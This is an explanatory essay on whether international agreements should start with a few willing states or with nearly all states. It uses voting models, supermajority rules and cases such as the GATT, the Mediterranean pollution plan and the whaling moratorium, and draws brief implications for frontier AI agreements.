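# Starting small and expanding: the trade-off between breadth and depth in international agreements, and what it means for frontier AI

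## Breadth, depth and the order in which states join

International agreements bind only the governments that join them, so governments that want a demanding agreement have to decide whom to start with. They can begin with the few states that are ready for strict rules, or they can bring in nearly everyone at the outset and accept whatever rules the larger group will agree to. Inviting nearly all the intended members at the start is called inclusive formation. Founding the agreement with some of them and admitting the rest over time is called sequential construction.

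Governments have used both routes. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began with six states. According to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, this was partly because other West European governments did not want to integrate their economies so far. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty on trade barriers, began more broadly in 1947, with twenty-three members that made up about 60 percent of the world's market economies. Its founders invited states widely and kept nobody out for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, was an early member.

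*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, observes that many multilateral organizations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have, and offers an explanation of why rational governments might choose to start small. The argument depends on what counts as a broad agreement and what counts as a deep one, and both terms are harder to define than they seem.

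### What the two words measure

Breadth is how many states belong to an agreement, or how much of the relevant activity its members account for. An agreement with few members can still cover most of the activity. When the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases came into force in 1989, it had only twenty-nine member states plus the European Community, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Protecting the ozone layer depends on that share, but the number of members also matters to negotiators, because each additional government has to agree. A broad agreement doesn't have to include every country, since a treaty to clean up the Black Sea, for example, concerns only the states on its shores.

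*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) counts only formal members as breadth and treats the range of issues a treaty covers as closer to depth.

Depth is how far an agreement requires states "to depart from what they would have done in its absence". The definition comes from an earlier article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They first considered calling a treaty deep if it captures most of the collective benefit that perfect cooperation would bring, but settled for the less ambitious definition because nobody can say what the perfect treaty would look like. It still requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. They suggested using the situation at the time of signing or projecting the trend of the years before, and admitted that either estimate is crude.

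Under this definition, some famous treaties look shallow. SALT II, the second of the Cold War agreements on strategic arms, required the United States and the Soviet Union to make significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also classed the early Montreal Protocol as shallow, partly because most of the cuts in emissions came before states had ratified it. That inference is less certain, because firms and governments that expect a treaty may start cutting early, in which case the treaty did cause the cuts.

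Depth on paper is how much a treaty's text requires, and depth in practice is how much states' behaviour actually changes. Bearce and colleagues study depth in practice. The difference mattered under the GATT, because members whose tariffs the treaty limited could protect their industries with other trade barriers or undervalued currencies instead. The 1996 article measures depth on paper, because states' compliance is judged against the level written into the treaty.

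Even on paper, an agreement's depth has several parts. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) splits it into design features, including how specific the obligations are, whether anyone monitors and enforces them, and whether poorer members get help. The United Nations climate convention required little of most states beyond reporting and review, while its Kyoto Protocol set numerical emission targets for a particular group of countries to meet by a fixed date. Calling a treaty simply "deep" or "shallow" hides such differences, since a treaty can have exact targets but no means of enforcing them.

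### Why depth is hard to sustain

States might want a deep agreement and still fail to keep one. The 1996 article gives an example of two states that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and consider equal cuts. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more, for a while, by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. For a cut of 5 percent, the threat of going back to high tariffs for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. The harshest threat available is a permanent return to high tariffs, and even that can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

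The 37 percent follows from the payoffs and the interest rate that the three scholars chose, so it is not a forecast for real tariffs. They did expect the link between depth and enforcement to hold wherever states can gain by cheating. That link made them suspicious of the finding that states nearly always comply with their treaties, which may be true because states sign treaties that require little of them.

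If some governments will face strong domestic pressure to break the rules, and the others know it, the whole group may settle for rules that are easy to keep. The 1996 article raises the possibility of leaving such governments out. The remaining members would lose whatever the excluded states might have contributed, but they could set a stricter standard and enforce it. The article leaves open whether states must then sometimes choose between solving a problem and building a community ("We do not know").

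### The Mediterranean plan

Their best-known example of a shallow consensus is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. Sixteen states attended the 1976 conference that produced a convention against pollution of the sea, and all but Syria signed the conference's final act. The convention named the sources of pollution and left the rules to separate protocols. Downs and colleagues judged that the plan reached agreement by "eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping" and by doing without enforcement. They called the result an embarrassing failure, with rising pollution and a collapsing ecosystem. Bernauer and colleagues quoted the passage seventeen years later as the standard illustration of the dilemma.

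The charge about dumping is overstated. The text of the 1976 protocol, as published by InforMEA, the United Nations portal for environmental treaties, prohibits outright the dumping of substances on its first list. Gabriela Kütting, writing about the plan in the *International Journal of Peace Studies*, adds that substances on a second list required a special permit and all other waste a general one. A later amended version, also on InforMEA, is deeper still, at least on paper, because it prohibits all dumping except of listed items.

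Kütting's own criticism is more precise and in some ways more damaging. The dumping rules did not cover routine discharges, such as the oil that tankers release when loading and unloading, although the plan's designers worried most about oil. The 1980 protocol on pollution from land listed substances for states to control but set no emission limits or deadlines, and governments promised to adopt guidelines gradually. They held meetings and reviews, and by the usual standards of diplomacy the plan was a success, because in such a divided region, Kütting writes, people treated cooperation itself as the achievement.

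So the plan is a fair example of many states agreeing on little, but it is weaker evidence that the number of states was the reason. We can't know what treaty five or six keen Mediterranean governments would have written on their own. Kütting points to other causes, including officials who aimed for what was administratively feasible and, for the offshore drilling protocol, heavy involvement by the oil industry. That protocol took nearly ten years to negotiate, and a smaller group might have faced the same lobbyists. Some of the damage in the 1996 account also had little to do with the plan's rules on dumping. For instance, fishermen were flouting a ban on long drift nets that came from the European Union.

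### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "trade-off between breadth and depth" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

One is that small groups can agree on more than large groups can. This compares agreements when they are founded. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, give the usual reason: a large founding group has a wider spread of preferences, which discourages deep cooperation. On this reasoning, size matters because larger groups tend to disagree more, so twenty like-minded governments could well agree to deeper cooperation than three that want different things.

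Another claim is that adding members makes an existing agreement shallower. Gilligan defines the trade-off as existing when a given member would have accepted a more cooperative policy had some other member stayed out. Bearce and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the GATT's practice of deciding by consensus, which gave every new member a veto over new rules and, for decades, let a government that had lost a trade dispute block the ruling. Either this claim or the one about founding groups can be true without the other. Chacha and Nussipov, for example, expect a trade-off when a group of states writes its initial trade agreement but not in the follow-up agreements.

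The distinctive claim of *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), in the wording that Gilligan quotes, is that "large multilaterals that start out small will tend to become deeper" than those that start with many members. This is not an argument against breadth, since both kinds of agreement end up large. Bearce and colleagues cite the paper for the idea that an agreement may lose effectiveness as it grows, but an agreement could lose some depth with every admission and still end up deeper than one that had admitted everyone at the start. To test the claim, a researcher needs to compare agreements of similar final size but different histories, because watching a single agreement weaken over the years cannot settle it.

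### Five states on a line

A small example shows how the claims differ. Suppose five states share a sea and are negotiating how much pollution each may release, as a percentage of what it releases now. All of them must accept the same percentage, called the treaty level, and a lower level means deeper cooperation. Each state has an ideal point, the treaty level it prefers. State A is the most willing, with an ideal point of 10, and State E is the most reluctant, with an ideal point of 90.

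A state's loss grows with the square of the distance between the treaty level and the state's ideal point, so a treaty 20 points from that ideal is four times as bad for the state as one 10 points away.

| State | Ideal point | Loss at treaty level 20 | Loss at treaty level 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| C | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 2,500 | 900 |
| E | 90 | 4,900 | 2,500 |

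Each state votes for whichever of two treaty levels is nearer its ideal point, and a simple majority of the five decides. A level of 40 beats 30 because C, D and E prefer it, and it beats 50 because A, B and C prefer it. No other level can beat 40 either, because it is the ideal point of C, the state in the middle, which political scientists call the median voter.

Suppose instead that A, B and C found the agreement by themselves. B is now in the middle, so the treaty level is 20. The smaller group's agreement is deeper, as the claim about small groups predicts, but only because its members were the most willing states; C, D and E on their own would have chosen 70. If D and E then join and the members vote again, C is back in the middle and the level rises to 40, which makes the agreement shallower.

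But the five would also have been at 40 if they had all started together. Under simple majority, starting small made no difference, so the claim about the route is false. For a small start to have a lasting effect, something has to hold the early treaty level in place.

A supermajority rule can do that. Suppose that any change needs two-thirds of the members, which with five members means four votes. D and E join a treaty set at 20 and propose to loosen it to 40. C votes with them, but A and B vote against, so the proposal fails by one vote and the founders' level survives. If the five had started at 50, that level would survive too, since only A, B and C would vote to tighten it to 40. Under such a rule, there is a range of treaty levels that no sufficient majority can overturn, and where the agreement settles within it depends on where it began.

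In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed a two-thirds voting rule. Gilligan retells their model with eleven states and a simple majority, and remarks that the change makes no difference to the substance. That is right for Gilligan's question, whether adding reluctant states makes a treaty shallower. But the claim about the order in which states join depends heavily on the voting rule.

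The example also assumes that all members accept one common level and that outvoted states stay and obey. Gilligan disputes both. Real treaties often set different levels for different members, and a government that dislikes the outcome can refuse to sign. D, which wants a level of 70, might well refuse to sign a treaty that sets it at 20.

Governments face the same choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few states host the leading developers, so an agreement among those states could cover most of the activity. But the systems also affect everyone else, including states that would have had no say in the rules. The states that host the developers may not be the ones that most want strict rules, so a founding group chosen for its willingness could have few members in common with one chosen for its share of the activity.

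## Why an agreement that starts with everyone follows its reluctant members

With five states on a line, anyone can find the stable range by trying out votes. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, gives a general rule in its Proposition 1 for any number of states, n, and any required majority, z, written as a fraction of the membership. States share one treaty level and vote as in the five-state example. If a proposal fails, the existing level stays in force.

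The states are numbered from 1, the most willing, to n, the most reluctant. A proposal needs U votes, where U is the smallest whole number that is at least z times n. The stable range runs from the ideal point of State L, where L = n − U + 1, to that of State U.

### Counting the votes

This can be proved by counting votes. Deepening the treaty lowers the level, so only states whose ideal points are below the current level can gain. If the current level is above State U's ideal point, States 1 to U would all prefer State U's ideal point, and they have just enough votes to pass the change. If the level is at or below State U's ideal point, at most U − 1 states want to go deeper, which leaves them at least one vote short.

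Loosening the treaty works the same way, except that we count U states down from State n, which leads to State L. States L to n have the votes to raise the level if, and only if, it is below State L's ideal point.

Downs and colleagues work through an example with 31 states and a two-thirds rule. Two-thirds of 31 is 20.67, so U is 21 and L is 11, and no vote can overturn a treaty level between the ideal points of State 11 and State 21. A higher threshold widens this range, to States 8 through 24 under a three-quarters rule and to all 31 states under unanimity. Under simple majority, U and L are both 16, so only one level is stable.

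Proposition 1 does not specify where in the range the first treaty will fall. Downs and colleagues expect it near State 16, the median voter, in the middle of the range. If negotiators compare drafts two at a time before anything is in force, the draft at State 16 beats every rival, just as State C's ideal point did among the five. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1991) credits the general theorem to the economist Duncan Black, who published it in 1948.

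That guess is reasonable on average, but a particular treaty could start some distance from it. *The optimal majority with an endogenous status quo* (Bucovetsky, 2003) found, in a related voting model, that the first proposer determines the policy and no later proposal defeats it. When the voters' preferences are symmetrical, raising the required majority spreads the possible outcomes further apart around the same average. A treaty that needs a larger majority may therefore depend more on who writes the first draft.

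### When every state grows more willing

Suppose the 31 states are again limiting pollution, and their ideal points are spaced one point apart, from 41 for State 1 to 71 for State 31. They sign a treaty at State 16's ideal point, 56. Then, as evidence of damage builds up, every ideal point falls by one each year.

After one year State 16 wants 55, so it would vote to tighten the treaty. But the treaty level is now State 17's ideal point, and only sixteen states want to go deeper. Each year one more state wants a deeper treaty, but a proposal to deepen it still fails. After five years the level is still 56, which is now State 21's ideal point. Twenty states want a deeper treaty and need one more vote.

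In the sixth year State 21 also moves above the treaty level, to 55, and only then can the treaty level rise. From then on, it rises as fast as State 21 does.

| Year | State 16's ideal point | State 21's ideal point | Treaty level, two-thirds rule | Treaty level, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 61 | 56 | 56 |
| 3 | 53 | 58 | 56 | 53 |
| 5 | 51 | 56 | 56 | 51 |
| 10 | 46 | 51 | 51 | 46 |
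| 15 | 41 | 46 | 46 | 41 |

States 21 to 31 form a bloc of eleven, just enough to block any change. If those eleven stopped growing more willing in year 10, the treaty would stay at 51 even if the other twenty came to want a complete ban. The treaty fairly reflected the whole group at first, but it has ended up at the level preferred by state 21, the most willing of the eleven reluctant states.

The willing states could get round this by waiting and then proposing one large change. If nobody held a vote until year 10, the treaty would still be at 56 and State 21 would want 51. A proposal of 47, offered as the only alternative to 56, would pass because 47 is slightly nearer to what State 21 wants. The willing states would get almost everything they wanted in one step. But State 21 would only vote for 47 if it believed that no milder proposal was coming. *The Limits of the Law of the Least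 Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) shows why expectations about later proposals matter, using an example in which both members of an organization prefer either of two reforms to the status quo. The reform that comes up last passes, because the member who prefers it can safely veto the other.

### Lower thresholds and later starts

Simple majority rule prevents most of this drift because it leaves no range within which the treaty can drift. When State 16's preference changes, the treaty can change to match, and eleven reluctant states can't block the other twenty.

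The European Union offers mixed evidence. Hovi and Sprinz describe how negotiations over catalytic converters stalled in the late 1980s, when decisions required unanimity and a large group of governments resisted standards for small cars. Agreement on an ambitious policy became possible once the rule changed to majority voting, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also helped. They also describe a counterexample from talks on emissions from large combustion plants. Britain was the least ambitious government and could have held out under unanimity, but it gave in after other governments compensated its former allies and left it isolated. The model does not account for such deals.

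In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity and consensus make up 79 percent of the decision rules in actual use, and simple majority makes up 1 percent. A two-thirds rule is therefore fairly permissive for an environmental agreement. If the 31 states had needed unanimity, their treaty would have stayed at 56 for fifteen years and then moved only as fast as State 31 did.

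The governments might instead delay the treaty until everyone is more willing. If they waited ten years, the median would want 46, and the new treaty would start there, while a treaty founded in year 0 would by then have reached only 51. But the late treaty would then stall too, and by year 15 both would be at 46. The delay would give the states a somewhat deeper agreement for five years, after ten years in which they had no agreement and pollution accumulated.

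Waiting looks better if willingness is about to level off. If ideal points stopped falling in year 10, the early treaty would stay at 51 and the late one at 46. But governments would have to know this in advance, and be confident that the reluctant states would become more willing at all.

### When states grow less willing

Now suppose the ideal points rise by one each year. The treaty at first stays at 56 while states move past it in the other direction. After five years it is at State 11's ideal point, and the twenty states that want a looser treaty are one vote short. By year 10 the median state wants 66, but the treaty has followed State 11 and risen only to 61. A simple majority rule would have let it rise to 66. The supermajority rule that held back the willing states in the first case now slows the loosening of the treaty they won.

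Hovi and Sprinz point out that when decisions require unanimity, the least enthusiastic party determines whether a measure is adopted, and the most enthusiastic party determines whether it is later repealed. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place no single member could get them lifted. Supermajority rules have a similar but weaker effect. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, a complete ban on trade in a species requires two-thirds of the votes. Ending the ban also requires two-thirds, so slightly more than one-third can keep it in place.

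The International Whaling Commission has had such a rule for decades. Changes to its binding regulations need three-quarters of the votes. It reached that threshold in 1982, when it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. A report of the Parliament of Australia explains that the moratorium continues unless three-quarters vote to lift it. *Fears that IWC might become a "whalers' club"* (MercoPress, 2006) reported that the moratorium's opponents had won a vote on a major issue for the first time, by 33 to 32. The vote passed a non-binding declaration. Ending the moratorium would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast.

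Japan tried to remove this obstacle in 2018 by proposing that a simple majority could change quotas and make other important decisions, according to the campaign group Animal Welfare Institute (2018). The Commission reaffirmed the moratorium that year and did not pass Japan's package of reforms, the Canadian research institute IISD (2018) reported. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda led another attempt to allow commercial whaling again, but the draft resolution was withdrawn on the last day of the meeting (Kessler, 2026).

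The rule has also frustrated the states that want more protection, which have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) reports that a vote that year came close, and *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026), in the German newspaper taz, reports that the proposal again lacked the majority it needed in 2026. Neither camp can reach three-quarters, so the moratorium is within the stable range, much as Proposition 1 predicts. It is less clear that governments have grown less willing. Any country can join the Commission by adhering to its convention, so new members may have shifted the balance without any old member changing its position.

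The rule would make a deeper agreement hard to loosen later, which gives reluctant states a reason to refuse one now. In the sixth year of the first example, State 21 would like to go from 56 to 55. But if it expects its enthusiasm to fade, it may vote no, because it would need twenty other states to get back to 56. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) studies bargaining in which preferences change and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next round. It finds that the parties disagree more often than they otherwise would, and that under some conditions patient parties with very similar preferences never agree on anything. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), which applies the idea to lawmaking, finds that this polarization gets worse as the institution requires more consensus. If governments think ahead in the same way, a treaty with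 a supermajority rule will be even slower to deepen than the table suggests.

### What the model takes for granted

All of this assumes that a vote binds the states that lose it, but under the whaling convention a state can free itself from a decision by lodging a formal objection. Earth Negotiations Bulletin recounts that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did this with the moratorium, though Japan later withdrew its objection.

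The model also doesn't include the option to leave. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with an objection of its own, and Japan left in 2019. Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counts only Iceland, Japan and Norway as whaling nations, and the moratorium binds none of them. The supermajority preserved the agreement's depth on paper, but some of the states most opposed to it stopped being subject to it. Leaving could also help willing states. If a reluctant bloc prevents twenty of them from deepening the agreement, they might leave and write a deeper treaty themselves.

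A reluctant government can also decline to sign in the first place. The political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when all the significant parties have to agree, they will do only what the least enthusiastic of them accepts. Hovi and Sprinz call this the law of the least ambitious program. On that view, a treaty that needed all 31 states would start near State 31's preferred level instead of drifting gradually towards the reluctant members. Underdal later narrowed the claim to states whose participation is indispensable. A first treaty near State 16's preferred level is plausible only if the more reluctant states would rather join and be outvoted than stay out.

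The model also has no cheating, however deep the treaty gets. Japan didn't openly defy the moratorium while it was a member, but it kept catching whales under scientific research permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales it caught.

Finally, the argument assumes that depth varies along one dimension and that all members are held to the same standard. Real treaties combine several kinds of depth, and Black's theorem does not carry over to choices with more than one dimension. Caplin and Nalebuff identify conditions under which a 64 percent majority rule guarantees an outcome that no alternative can defeat, so a two-thirds rule may provide some stability that a simple majority can't. The single standard matters too, because if members could take on different obligations, the twenty willing states could go deeper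 without the consent of the other eleven.

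## How admitting states in order of willingness changes the outcome

In sequential construction, the most willing states set a deep treaty level among themselves and then admit the rest in order of willingness, so reluctant states vote later. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* claims that this strategy "dramatically mitigates the breadth-depth trade-off".

The claim rests on Propositions 2 and 3. Under majority rule, the founders gain only during the years they spend waiting for other states to become more willing to cooperate (Proposition 2), while under supermajority rules, part of the gain can be permanent (Proposition 3). Both propositions assume, as before, that all members share one treaty level and that states obey votes they have lost. Founders must also benefit from each additional member, for instance because one more state is now limiting its pollution, or they would have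 no reason to admit anyone.

### Waiting for the candidates

According to Proposition 2, founders under majority rule admit a state only if the benefit of its membership immediately outweighs what they lose from the shallower treaty it will help vote through. They never accept an initial loss for the sake of later gains.

Candidates become more willing over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If a state's ideal point starts at u₀ and eventually settles at u∞, then after t years it is:

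u(t) = u∞ + (u₀ − u∞)e^(−λt)

At the start the exponential term equals one, so the formula gives u₀. The term then shrinks towards zero, so the value approaches u∞. λ sets the speed. With λ at 0.2, the remaining gap to u∞ halves about every three and a half years.

Suppose three founders want to limit pollution and have ideal points of 10, 12 and 14. Under majority rule their treaty level is 12. Four candidates start at 40 and move towards 14, with an ideal point of 14 + 26e^(−0.2t) after t years. They apply as a bloc, because a candidate that joined alone would lose every vote. Each founder gains 9 a year from each extra member, measured on the same scale as its loss from a treaty level it dislikes.

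If all four join, the agreement has seven members, and the middle one is a newcomer. The treaty level jumps from 12 to whatever the newcomers want. Each year, the middle founder again loses the square of the distance between the treaty level and its ideal point, and gains 36 from the four extra members.

| Year | Candidates' ideal point | Middle founder's loss if they join | Gain from four members | Balance |
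|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 784 | 36 | −748 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 134 | 36 | −98 |
| 9.4 | 18 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 15 | 15.3 | 11 | 36 | +25 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 6 | 36 | +30 |

The middle founder breaks even when the candidates reach 18, which takes about 9.4 years. The founder at 14 would agree after 7.1 years, and the founder at 10 after 12.1. Admission needs two votes out of three, so the candidates enter after 9.4 years. If it needed every founder's consent, they would wait almost three years longer.

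Under majority rule, the founders do best to admit a candidate at the break-even point. The treaty's depth in any year is whatever the middle member wants that year, regardless of when anybody joined. Early admission would therefore leave the founders worse off for several years, with no later gain. If they waited past the break-even point, they would lose a yearly benefit without making the eventual treaty deeper.

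### A gain that ends when the others join

When the four candidates join, the treaty level rises from 12 to 18, then falls towards 14 as their ideal point does. If all seven states had started together, the level would have begun at 40 and fallen to 18 after the same 9.4 years. From then on, the treaty would be the same in both cases.

With seven members and simple majority voting, only one level is stable, so the order of entry can't affect the final treaty. All the gain from starting small comes during the transition.

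The founders can still gain a lot by starting small, even though the final treaty is the same either way. Admitting everyone at the outset would have lowered the middle founder's total balance over the first 9.4 years by about 1,790. Once the newcomers have settled at 14, their membership is worth 32 a year to that founder, so making up the loss would take 56 years at that rate.

This makes it hard to test the claim that large agreements become deeper if they start small. Under majority rule, a researcher who compared the two agreements after the candidates had joined would find no difference in depth. A researcher who compared them earlier would find a big difference, but would be comparing an agreement of three members with one of seven.

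### A gain that lasts

Proposition 3 applies when states have stopped changing their minds and any change to the treaty needs a supermajority. Suppose fifteen states are numbered from most willing (State 1) to most reluctant (State 15). States 1 to 5 form the agreement and set the treaty level at State 3's ideal point. The others join one at a time, in that order, and a two-thirds majority can change the treaty.

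With eight members, the five states from State 4 to State 8 want a looser treaty, but they need six votes. The ninth member gives them the sixth vote. The level then moves to State 4's ideal point and stops there, because State 4 doesn't want to loosen the treaty any further.

| Members | Votes needed under two-thirds | Whose ideal point sets the level, two-thirds | Whose ideal point sets the level, majority |
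|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | State 3 | State 3 |
| 7 | 5 | State 3 | State 4 |
| 9 | 6 | State 4 | State 5 |
| 11 | 8 | State 4 | State 6 |
| 13 | 9 | State 5 | State 7 |
| 15 | 10 | State 6 | State 8 |

In general, if the treaty sits at State k's ideal point and changes need a fraction z of the votes, the level first moves when the total membership, including the founders, reaches k/(1 − z). Here, k is 3 and changes need two-thirds of the votes, so the level first moves at nine members. Under a three-quarters rule, it would not move until the twelfth member joined, and under unanimity the newcomers could never loosen the treaty without State 3's consent.

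The same fifteen states, voting under the same two-thirds rule, can end up with quite different treaties depending on who joins first. If all fifteen had started together, any level between the ideal points of State 6 and State 10 would have been stable, and the first treaty would probably have been near State 8's. Starting with the willing states takes the agreement to State 6's ideal point, the deepest level in that range. Starting with the five most reluctant states and adding the more willing ones would take it to State 10's, the shallowest.

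However deep the founders make their first treaty, they can't keep it deeper than State 6's level once there are fifteen members. It would have fallen to that level even if State 1 had written the first treaty alone. In a large agreement with a two-thirds rule, the founders can hold the treaty about a third of the way from the most willing state to the most reluctant, where otherwise it would be about halfway. To keep more of their original depth, they have to stop admitting states or choose a higher threshold.

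A move from State 8 to State 6 is useful, but "dramatically" seems to overstate it. The gain is larger if states are still becoming more willing when the agreement begins. In the earlier example with 31 states, whose ideal points all fell by one a year, the inclusive treaty stood at 51 by year 10.

Suppose instead that only the five most willing of those 31 states found the agreement, under the same two-thirds rule. Their treaty level starts at 43 and falls to 34 by year 10. If they then admit the other 26, the level rises to State 11's ideal point, which by then is 41. This makes the treaty seven points shallower, but it is still ten points deeper than the inclusive one.

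That difference is permanent if the states stop changing in year 10, but it disappears if they keep growing more willing. In that case, the treaty at 41 stays there, because State 21 and the states beyond it still want something looser, while the inclusive treaty continues to fall by a point a year until it also reaches 41 in year 20. From then on, both follow State 21. A lasting gain therefore depends on states' preferences having settled by the time the last members join.

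### How much the founders stand to gain

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* notes that the value of admitting states in order of willingness depends on how much states' preferences vary, how fast those preferences change and how heavily states discount the future.

If the fifteen states' ideal points are spaced one point apart, a treaty that ends at State 6's ideal point instead of State 8's is two points deeper, and if they are spaced ten points apart, it is twenty points deeper. States that already agree therefore have little to gain from choosing the founders carefully.

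The slower the candidates move, the longer the founders have to do without them. If the four candidates had moved a tenth as fast, with λ at 0.02, they would have entered after 94 years. They would never enter if each extra member were worth only 1 to the founders, because the middle founder would then admit them only once they reached 14, a level they approach but never reach.

Discounting does not affect the date of entry under Proposition 2, because the founders compare costs and benefits within the same year. But it reduces the value of the lasting gain, most of which arrives late. A government that discounts at 10 percent a year values a benefit twenty years away at 15 percent of what it would be worth today, compared with 55 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent.

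The subject of the treaty also matters, and the 1998 paper ranks security as less suited to this approach than trade or the environment. Downs (1998) argues in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the small agreement has to be worth having on its own, and that in security or human rights an agreement without the recalcitrant states "may accomplish next to nothing". One example is a ban on research into anti-ballistic missile systems signed only by developing states. In such cases Downs would invite everyone, or leave out no more than a handful of difficult states. This is relevant to frontier AI to the extent that governments treat it as a security matter.

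The difficulty does not rule out every small security agreement. In 1997, more than a hundred states were ready to sign the treaty banning land mines, although Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq refused to take part. Downs argues that the treaty passes the test because many of the signatories had mines on their own territory. Cambodia alone was thought to have more than ten million. A state that clears its own fields benefits whatever Russia does, unlike a state that gives up a weapon its rival keeps.

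The worked example of the three founders doesn't show this problem because every additional member in it is worth the same. In a security agreement, one state may be worth more than all the others together, and it may also be the most reluctant. The founders would then have to choose between admitting it early, on its terms, and running a deep agreement that achieves little without it.

### Who chooses the next member

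The strategy also requires the founders to control who joins and when. They have that control at first, but new members normally get a vote on later admissions. Roberts (1999), in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, studies organizations whose members choose the membership, and therefore the future electorate, and gives the European Union and NATO as examples. A founder in such an organization has to consider whom a candidate will vote to admit as well as what treaty level it will want.

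Suppose the four candidates in the first example were willing to join separately. The middle founder could then benefit from admitting three of them immediately. With six members, four votes are needed to change the treaty. The founder at 14 and the three newcomers would raise the level from 12 to 14, but the newcomers couldn't raise it further by themselves. The middle founder would lose 4 a year and gain 27. The newcomers would have enough votes to set the level themselves only if the fourth candidate also joined.

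For that reason the middle founder wants to keep the fourth candidate out for 13.9 years. But the three newcomers want to admit it, and they need only one more vote. The founder at 14 will vote with them after 10.8 years, once the candidates' ideal point has fallen to 17. So the fourth candidate enters about three years earlier than the middle founder wants.

Founders can also misjudge a candidate. *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, by Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin, simulates organizations whose members see an applicant's position imperfectly, and less accurately the further it is from their own. Members vote for an applicant if they think it will move the median towards them, and applicants that get in vote on later ones. The simulation covered 100 founding groups of 4 to 30 members, each run 300 times with 150 applications per run.

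The median moved furthest when the founding group was small and its members were bunched in different parts of the line. Starting small is therefore risky, because a few mistaken admissions can shift a small group more than a large one. Spreading the founding members evenly along the line gave some protection. The simulation probably exaggerates the role of mistakes, though, because its members gain nothing from growth itself and would never admit anyone if they all saw applicants accurately. In the model of sequential construction, even well-informed founders have a reason to expand.

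Gray and colleagues use the South American trade bloc Mercosur as an example. Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay founded it in 1991 with a commitment to open markets. It later admitted Venezuela, whose president, Hugo Chávez, had very different ideas. A former Brazilian foreign minister said that the members "thought they could influence Chavez, but he can't be influenced". But Brazil and Argentina had both been through economic crises, and Venezuelan oil appealed to them. They may have understood that Venezuela was a poor fit and wanted the oil anyway.

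Hungary's entry into the European Union may be a better example of a plain misjudgement. The Loop's *The key question for the EU is not whether to enlarge* cites it to show the danger of overestimating a candidate's democratic credentials. Admitting states in order of willingness rewards candidates for appearing more willing than they are while they are applying.

In practice, governments often choose members for reasons other than willingness. Davis and Pratt (2020) examined the membership of 231 economic organizations between 1949 and 2014 and found that security ties helped determine which states joined, both at the founding and later. An ally with protectionist policies may therefore join before a free-trading rival. The founders may also be unable to keep other states waiting. Anghel and Jones (2024), in *The enlargement of international organizations*, argue that some organizations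 produce benefits that become more attractive and accessible to outsiders over time, and that these organizations come under pressure to grow beyond the size that best suits their members.

### Whether membership changes what states want

In Propositions 2 and 3, candidates become more willing at the same speed whether they are inside or outside the agreement. If membership itself made states more willing, excluding reluctant states would also keep them reluctant.

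Some scholars of international law, whom Downs calls transformationalists, believe that governments acquire new information and new preferences by deliberating together within an institution. They therefore recommend nearly universal membership, soft initial commitments, decisions by near-unanimity, and negotiation rather than punishment when a state falls short. The last two reassure reluctant governments that nobody will force them into anything. But requiring near-unanimity also means that the treaty can deepen only if membership eventually changes the minds of almost all of them.

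Downs replies that governments usually change their positions because costs change. American chemical companies developed substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, which gave them a reason to lobby for the Montreal Protocol. A ban on oil-based drilling fluids in the north-east Atlantic became easier once water-based ones existed, and satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for on-site inspections. States outside an agreement can see new technology and evidence almost as soon as its members can.

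Downs also points to deliberations that led nowhere, such as those between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, and to the delay involved in waiting for deliberation to work. France and Germany could have begun with a weak agreement that Britain found unthreatening and then tried to persuade Britain to go further, but Downs doubts that Europe would have integrated as quickly that way. Downs compared twenty-one environmental agreements and found that those built up gradually had become deeper than those designed on transformationalist lines.

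These examples show that costs matter, but not that membership has no effect. Better evidence on the effect of membership has since come from *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences* (Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin, 2022), which analysed governments' annual speeches in the United Nations General Debate from 1971 to 2014. These speeches are useful evidence because governments don't coordinate them and no decisions depend on them. The researchers scored each speech by how much closer its vocabulary was to the European Union's statement than to Russia's, then repeated the scoring with the United States in place of Russia.

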